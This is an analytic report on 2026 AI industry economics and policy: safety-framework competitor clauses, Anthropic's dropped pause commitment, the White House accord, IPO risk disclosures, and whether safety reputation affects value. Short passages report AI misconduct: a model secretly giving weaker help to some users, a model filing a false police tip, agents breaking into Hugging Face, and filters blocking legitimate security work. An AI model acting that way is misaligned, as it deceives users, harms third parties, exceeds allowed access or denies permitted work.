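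### When a rival releases first

Some safety frameworks, including OpenAI's since April 2025, let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" in that case, but promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

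Anthropic's 2024 framework had a comparable clause. The company could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

These clauses rest on a reasonable argument. Suppose a rival of Larch, the invented developer, releases a model that gives anyone detailed help with hacking. Larch's similar model has strict filters, so criminals will use the rival's instead. The filters now prevent little harm, and Larch loses honest customers who dislike the interruptions.

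A second unfiltered model can still add to the danger, because it may be cheaper, better at some attacks, or available after the authorities shut down the rival's. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, going further than a clause for exceptional cases. The new version of its framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company now treats slowing down as a step for all developers to take together. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but won't take on the rest of its plan for "pacing the frontier" (controlling how fast the most capable AI advances)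 unless others do too. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.

Anthropic's position makes sense if a pause would only give the lead to a less careful developer. It is also convenient, because the company can keep training and selling models until all its main rivals agree to slow down. An outsider can't easily tell which reason matters more. One sign of sincerity would be Anthropic's support for a binding rule that would end its lead.

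A developer can hold back a model without having promised to, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public six weeks after dropping its pause commitment. In a risk report under the new framework, Anthropic rated the model's overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring and security. But limiting sales is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training, and Anthropic had two more capable models ready by June.

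Anthropic also tried to slow its rivals down. At launch, Fable deliberately gave weaker help to anyone using it to build frontier models, without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of usage. It said it was concerned about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but it also gains commercially if competitors can't use its best model to catch up. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* called the restriction the most controversial part of the launch. Anthropic then kept the restriction but made it visible to customers, with Fable openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8.

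Rivals and customers also pushed Anthropic towards more flexible access. Strict filters had frustrated people who do legitimate security work. By September OpenAI, like Anthropic, was widely selling a model with safeguards and keeping its strongest hacking abilities for trusted users. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and blocked fewer requests from those it had vetted. Both companies kept restrictions despite the competition, perhaps because they expected officials to step in if they removed them.

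### The White House accord

The June restrictions came while the government was still building a system for reviewing new models. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary reviews. OpenAI's experience showed that refusing one might be difficult in practice, since officials had just used export controls against its main competitor.

On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls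 are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord applies the same dates to five competing developers and a chip maker, so none of them can complain that an audit puts it at a disadvantage to the others. It is a small example of the industry-wide approach Anthropic says it wants. But it does not require anyone to slow down, and the companies have promised to meet its deadlines but are not legally required to. Each company must also choose its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an awkward order.

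When Anthropic and OpenAI announced their cryptographic findings, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the administration's AI task force, said the companies had committed in the accord to act responsibly and in the best interest of Americans and the world. The accord may have encouraged them to work with the government, but both were sharing models with officials before they signed it. They are keeping the dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they reported the weaknesses before or after 29 September.

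## Does a reputation for safety raise or lower a developer's value?

A developer that holds back a model or refuses a contract gives up sales, but it may win customers and staff who trust it more. Its reputation for safety could therefore raise or lower its valuation.

| What happens | Effect on value | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses trust the developer | Raises | Cautious buyers, such as banks, stay even when a rival's model is better |
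| Researchers want to work there | Raises | Fewer staff leave than at rivals offering similar pay |
| Its models cause fewer accidents | Raises | Lower costs for insurance, lawsuits and lost service |
| It delays or restricts products | Lowers | Rivals gain sales in the meantime |
| It refuses contracts | Lowers | It loses the contract, and perhaps related customers |
| Officials turn hostile | Lowers | It faces orders and investigations that rivals avoid |
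| Directors may put the mission before profit | Lowers | Investors pay less for each dollar of its sales |

There is little evidence on how a reputation for safety affects staffing or accidents. Anthropic warned investors that employees might leave if it abandoned its values, so it evidently thinks its reputation helps it recruit. But researchers resigned publicly from both Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026. Both companies have also had embarrassing incidents. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July. OpenAI disclosed the same month that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A few such cases can't establish which company is safer, especially since a careful developer may report more of its own mistakes.

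### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus has about 70,000 words on risks, compared with 50,000 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 16,000 for Meta, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies write risk sections partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. The length is therefore weak evidence of how likely any of the risks are.

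Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own safeguards "are incomplete". It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, a good safety record might save a developer money on ordinary claims, but the developer still could not fully insure itself against the worst ones.

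Anthropic also told investors that its safety positions were a political risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company thought criticism by "influential political figures" might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic expects to continue its political advocacy anyway.

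Anthropic warned of "significant reputational harm" from its dispute with the Pentagon, however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Winning in court would not entirely remove this risk, because some cautious buyers will avoid any supplier that is fighting the government.

Anthropic also reminded investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it may not maximise profit. But experts interviewed by Ortutay said the filing leaves the company wide leeway in measuring the public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

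Anthropic had sounded firmer in court, where it argued that dropping its limits on military use "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", according to the Northern District of California. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus, by contrast, plays down the company's willingness to give up profit for safety. Anthropic had a reason to adjust its emphasis for each audience, because a statement of principle supported its free-speech claim, while investors might pay less for a company that would sacrifice a lot of profit.

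### Do investors pay less because of Anthropic's governance?

Investors may pay less for a company whose directors can put its mission first, a reduction analysts call a governance discount. Axios suggested in June, without estimating the size, that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead to such a discount, particularly if something like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that status.

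Governance makes up a fifth of the score that Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, gives AI businesses for quality. In June he gave Anthropic 8.0 out of 10 for governance, but thought the prospectus might move that to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any part of the score. A fall to 5.5 would lower Anthropic's overall score from 8.2 to 7.7. At the $117.7 billion per point that investors were paying in June, that half point is worth about $59 billion, or 6% of the valuation.

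That 6% is only a rough indication, because investors don't pay a fixed amount per point when they buy shares. Rolfes also worried about founder control and delays at the regulator, which have little to do with safety. Alphabet and Meta also have powerful founders, but no legal duty to the public.

Rolfes put Anthropic, which had the best safety grade, at 20.5 times annualised revenue in June, OpenAI at 26 to 34 times, and xAI, which had a failing grade, at 78 times. These figures are only weak evidence of a discount for safety. xAI's valuation came from a deal between two companies that Elon Musk controlled. Investors also paid more for OpenAI than for Anthropic relative to revenue, even though both are public benefit corporations and OpenAI's directors work under a stricter rule on safety. By early December Anthropic's multiple had caught up with OpenAI's, although neither company's legal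 form had changed.

The listing provides little further evidence. Investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer after Anthropic disclosed its whole governance structure. They accepted the structure at $83 a share, but they might have paid more without it.

An event study would be a better test. It measures how far a share price moves when news comes out, after subtracting the movement of similar shares. But Anthropic had no daily market price in February, when the Pentagon excluded it, or in September, when the appeals court upheld the exclusion. Its funding rounds are only a crude substitute. Its valuation multiple had already fallen from 36 the previous September to 27 in February, and it fell again to 21 in May, so the dispute had no obvious effect.

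The D.C. Circuit's decision on whether to rehear the case could be the first good chance for such a study. If Anthropic's shares rose or fell sharply that day while other AI shares barely moved, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much government hostility affects the company's market value.

### The losses Anthropic forecast in court

When Anthropic sued the government on 9 March, its executives told the court what the Pentagon's actions might cost the company. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports their main figures.

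| Loss forecast or reported | Amount |
|---|---|
| Current and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year |
| Expected revenue from a partner that switched models for a Food and Drug Administration project | More than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million |
| One paused contract | $15 million |
| One financial technology customer that halved its contract | $5 million |
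| Anthropic's entire business, if the government's actions stood | "Multiple billions" of 2026 revenue |

The itemised losses come to about $450 million, if none of them overlap and Anthropic lost every disrupted deal. That is 1% of its annualised revenue in the second quarter. The much larger estimate came from the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who allowed for customers that might take a "maximal reading" of the government's orders and leave even if they did no military work. More than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

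Four days before the lawsuit, Amodei had written in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both he and Rao could be right, because he was describing what the Pentagon's letter legally covered and Rao was estimating how frightened customers might behave. They also chose their figures for different reasons, since Amodei wanted to stop customers leaving and Rao had to convince a judge that the harm was serious.

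Anthropic's revenue then rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Rao's forecast assumed that the government's measures would stay in force, but Judge Lin suspended most of them on 26 March, so the rise doesn't prove him wrong. In a later order, she accepted that the suspension had limited the damage.

In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation, and no other court suspended it. Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from about $71 billion late that month to $81 billion at the end of October, so the narrower exclusion had no visible effect on total sales.

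Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute. A loss of $3 billion, for instance, would be only about 5% of its likely 2026 revenue and hard to detect in a company growing so quickly. But its sales far exceeded what Coatue had forecast before the dispute.

Rao also expected the dispute to make raising money more expensive. In May, investors bought shares at two and a half times the February valuation.

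### What app users did

On 28 February, within a day of OpenAI announcing its Pentagon deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. This figure comes from the app-data firm Sensor Tower, whose analyst Lee (2026) covered the days up to 3 March in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| US app figures | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
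| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Each percentage compares one day with the day before. Claude's downloads therefore doubled in two days, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 60%. On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's downloads fell back to about their level before Friday's rise.

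The rise in deletions probably hurt OpenAI less than it sounds. Sensor Tower published percentages, not numbers of users, and even after a fourfold rise, deletions can be few compared with an app's total audience. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Some of ChatGPT's weekend fall in users was probably normal, because people use it for work and study. Its daily US app users were only 2% below the previous week's level, though visits to its website fell by 17%.

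According to the OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), a boycott campaign called QuitGPT "mobilized" more than 1.5 million people. Some of them may never have paid for ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure cancelled subscriptions.

Claude's growth among consumers began before that weekend and continued well after it. Daily sign-ups had tripled since November, Anthropic said in Semafor's *Downloads of Anthropic’s Claude surge after Pentagon spat* (2026). The research firm Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million Americans, found that paid subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributed the rise to new products and viral marketing as well as the dispute. By late June, Claude had 75% more paying consumers than in January, according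 to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

Most of the new subscribers chose the $20-a-month plan. To replace the $150 million of Pentagon business, Anthropic would need about 625,000 of them to stay for a full year. Indagari's percentages don't show whether the dispute brought in that many.

People may also have switched for reasons other than safety. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, and some customers may simply have liked that the company stood up to President Trump. That kind of reputation attracts some customers and angers others, including officials.

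### Do business customers follow reputation or model quality?

Rolfes estimated that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so their reasons for buying matter more than those of app users. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks which AI developers its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time.

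Anthropic took that lead soon after the dispute, but most of the growth behind it came before. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* reports that Anthropic's share had been below 8% a year earlier, and that by February it was already winning about 70% of its direct contests with OpenAI. OpenAI's share was about 32% at both the start and end of that year. Many businesses were adding Claude without dropping ChatGPT. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian, reports that 16% paid for both in early 2026, twice as many as a year before.

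Ramp's figures count the businesses that pay, not how much they spend, and most of those businesses are American, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. The figures also don't show why anyone chose Claude. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian wondered whether the choice of model was becoming a signal of identity, like the colour of message bubbles on an iPhone. If so, reputation helps to sell Claude, but customers are following fashion more than judging safety. He also doubted that the lead was secure, writing in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's coding tool Codex did the same tasks for less money and that customers could switch at minimal cost.

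Another explanation is that businesses buy the best model and give little weight to its maker's principles. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most of Anthropic's growth also came from existing customers spending more on Claude, which is more consistent with a useful product than with a surge of admiration for the company in March.

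Anthropic's third quarter supports this explanation. Revenue growth slowed sharply even though a federal judge had just ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech. That ruling can hardly have hurt Anthropic's reputation with customers who cared about safety. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on model quality. Anthropic released new models in September, and its growth picked up in October. Its reputation did not obviously worsen and then improve over those months, so reputation alone can't explain the pattern.

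Safety concerns can also affect quality, however. Fable's stricter filters interrupted ordinary coding work, and the export controls took the model offline for 19 days. Customers who left for either reason would appear to have left over quality, even though a safety measure or an official's safety worry had made the product worse.

OpenAI's sales stopped growing in the autumn even though it had a strong model in Astra, which is harder to explain by model quality. Some customers may have disliked its dismissal of three safety researchers, which became public on 1 October. But OpenAI had kept growing for months after its Pentagon deal, which was much more widely noticed, so competition from Anthropic's new models is a likelier cause. Overall, quality seems to explain most of what businesses bought in 2026, while reputation probably gave Claude a smaller boost, mainly among consumers.

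### Which safety commitments have cost developers anything?

Sam Altman's complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" raises a real problem, since any developer can claim to be careful. One way to judge such claims is to look for costly signals, meaning actions that would be too damaging for a company to take if it didn't mean what it said.

Suppose Larch, the invented developer, and a careless rival both promise to put safety first. Either can make that promise without giving anything up, so it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. Each is then offered a $500 million contract for work that both have called unsafe. If Larch refuses and the rival accepts, the refusal is evidence that Larch takes safety seriously. It is much weaker evidence if Larch expected the refusal to bring in $600 million of other business, because a company interested only in money would have refused too.

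A company can also make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how the US government could reassure rival countries about its use of AI, argues that reputational risk is probably not enough to make such promises credible. Anthropic's experience suggests the same is true of companies. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause training, and by May its valuation had more than doubled.

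Developers have paid some measurable costs, although most of these choices may also have benefited them.

| Developer | Choice | Known cost | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused two military uses | More than $150 million a year of Pentagon business | Popularity with consumers |
| Anthropic | Barred Chinese-controlled companies | Several hundred million dollars of revenue | Harder for Chinese rivals to copy Claude |
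| Anthropic | Withheld Mythos Preview from the public | Two months of general sales, and up to $100 million of free usage | Publicity, and lower demand for its computers |
| OpenAI | Limited Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers | Not disclosed | Less risk of a government order |
| Google | Left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest | A chance to win part of $100 million | Less conflict with staff |

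Anthropic has paid the largest known costs for safety, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the most convincing case. Hegseth had specified the punishment two days before the refusal, and Amodei could not have counted on a rush of new subscribers to make up for it. Meta and SpaceX are not publicly known to have given up comparable sums. But a reputation can exaggerate the difference between companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gave Anthropic a score of 80%, slightly below OpenAI's.

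Anthropic's sacrifices have also been affordable. The Pentagon business was worth about 1% of its annualised revenue in February. If the ban on Chinese-controlled companies cost $300 million, the loss was equal to 6% of annualised revenue when Anthropic introduced the ban. Pausing training could have made the company lose its place among the leading developers, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in the same month that it refused to give in to the Pentagon. So far it has been willing to give up some sales for its principles, but not to fall behind its rivals.

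Anthropic, for example, could with little effort publish the share of its computing power that it devotes to safety, which METR was trying to check when the company withdrew from that part of the review. The figure would be informative because a developer that spends heavily on safety should gain from publishing it, while one that mainly advertises safety would have a reason to hide it.

Delaying its best model while a competitor sold a similar one would be a more expensive test for Anthropic. If the delay cut its sales by a tenth for three months, Anthropic would lose about $2 billion at October's sales rate, more than 13 times the yearly value of the Pentagon business it gave up.
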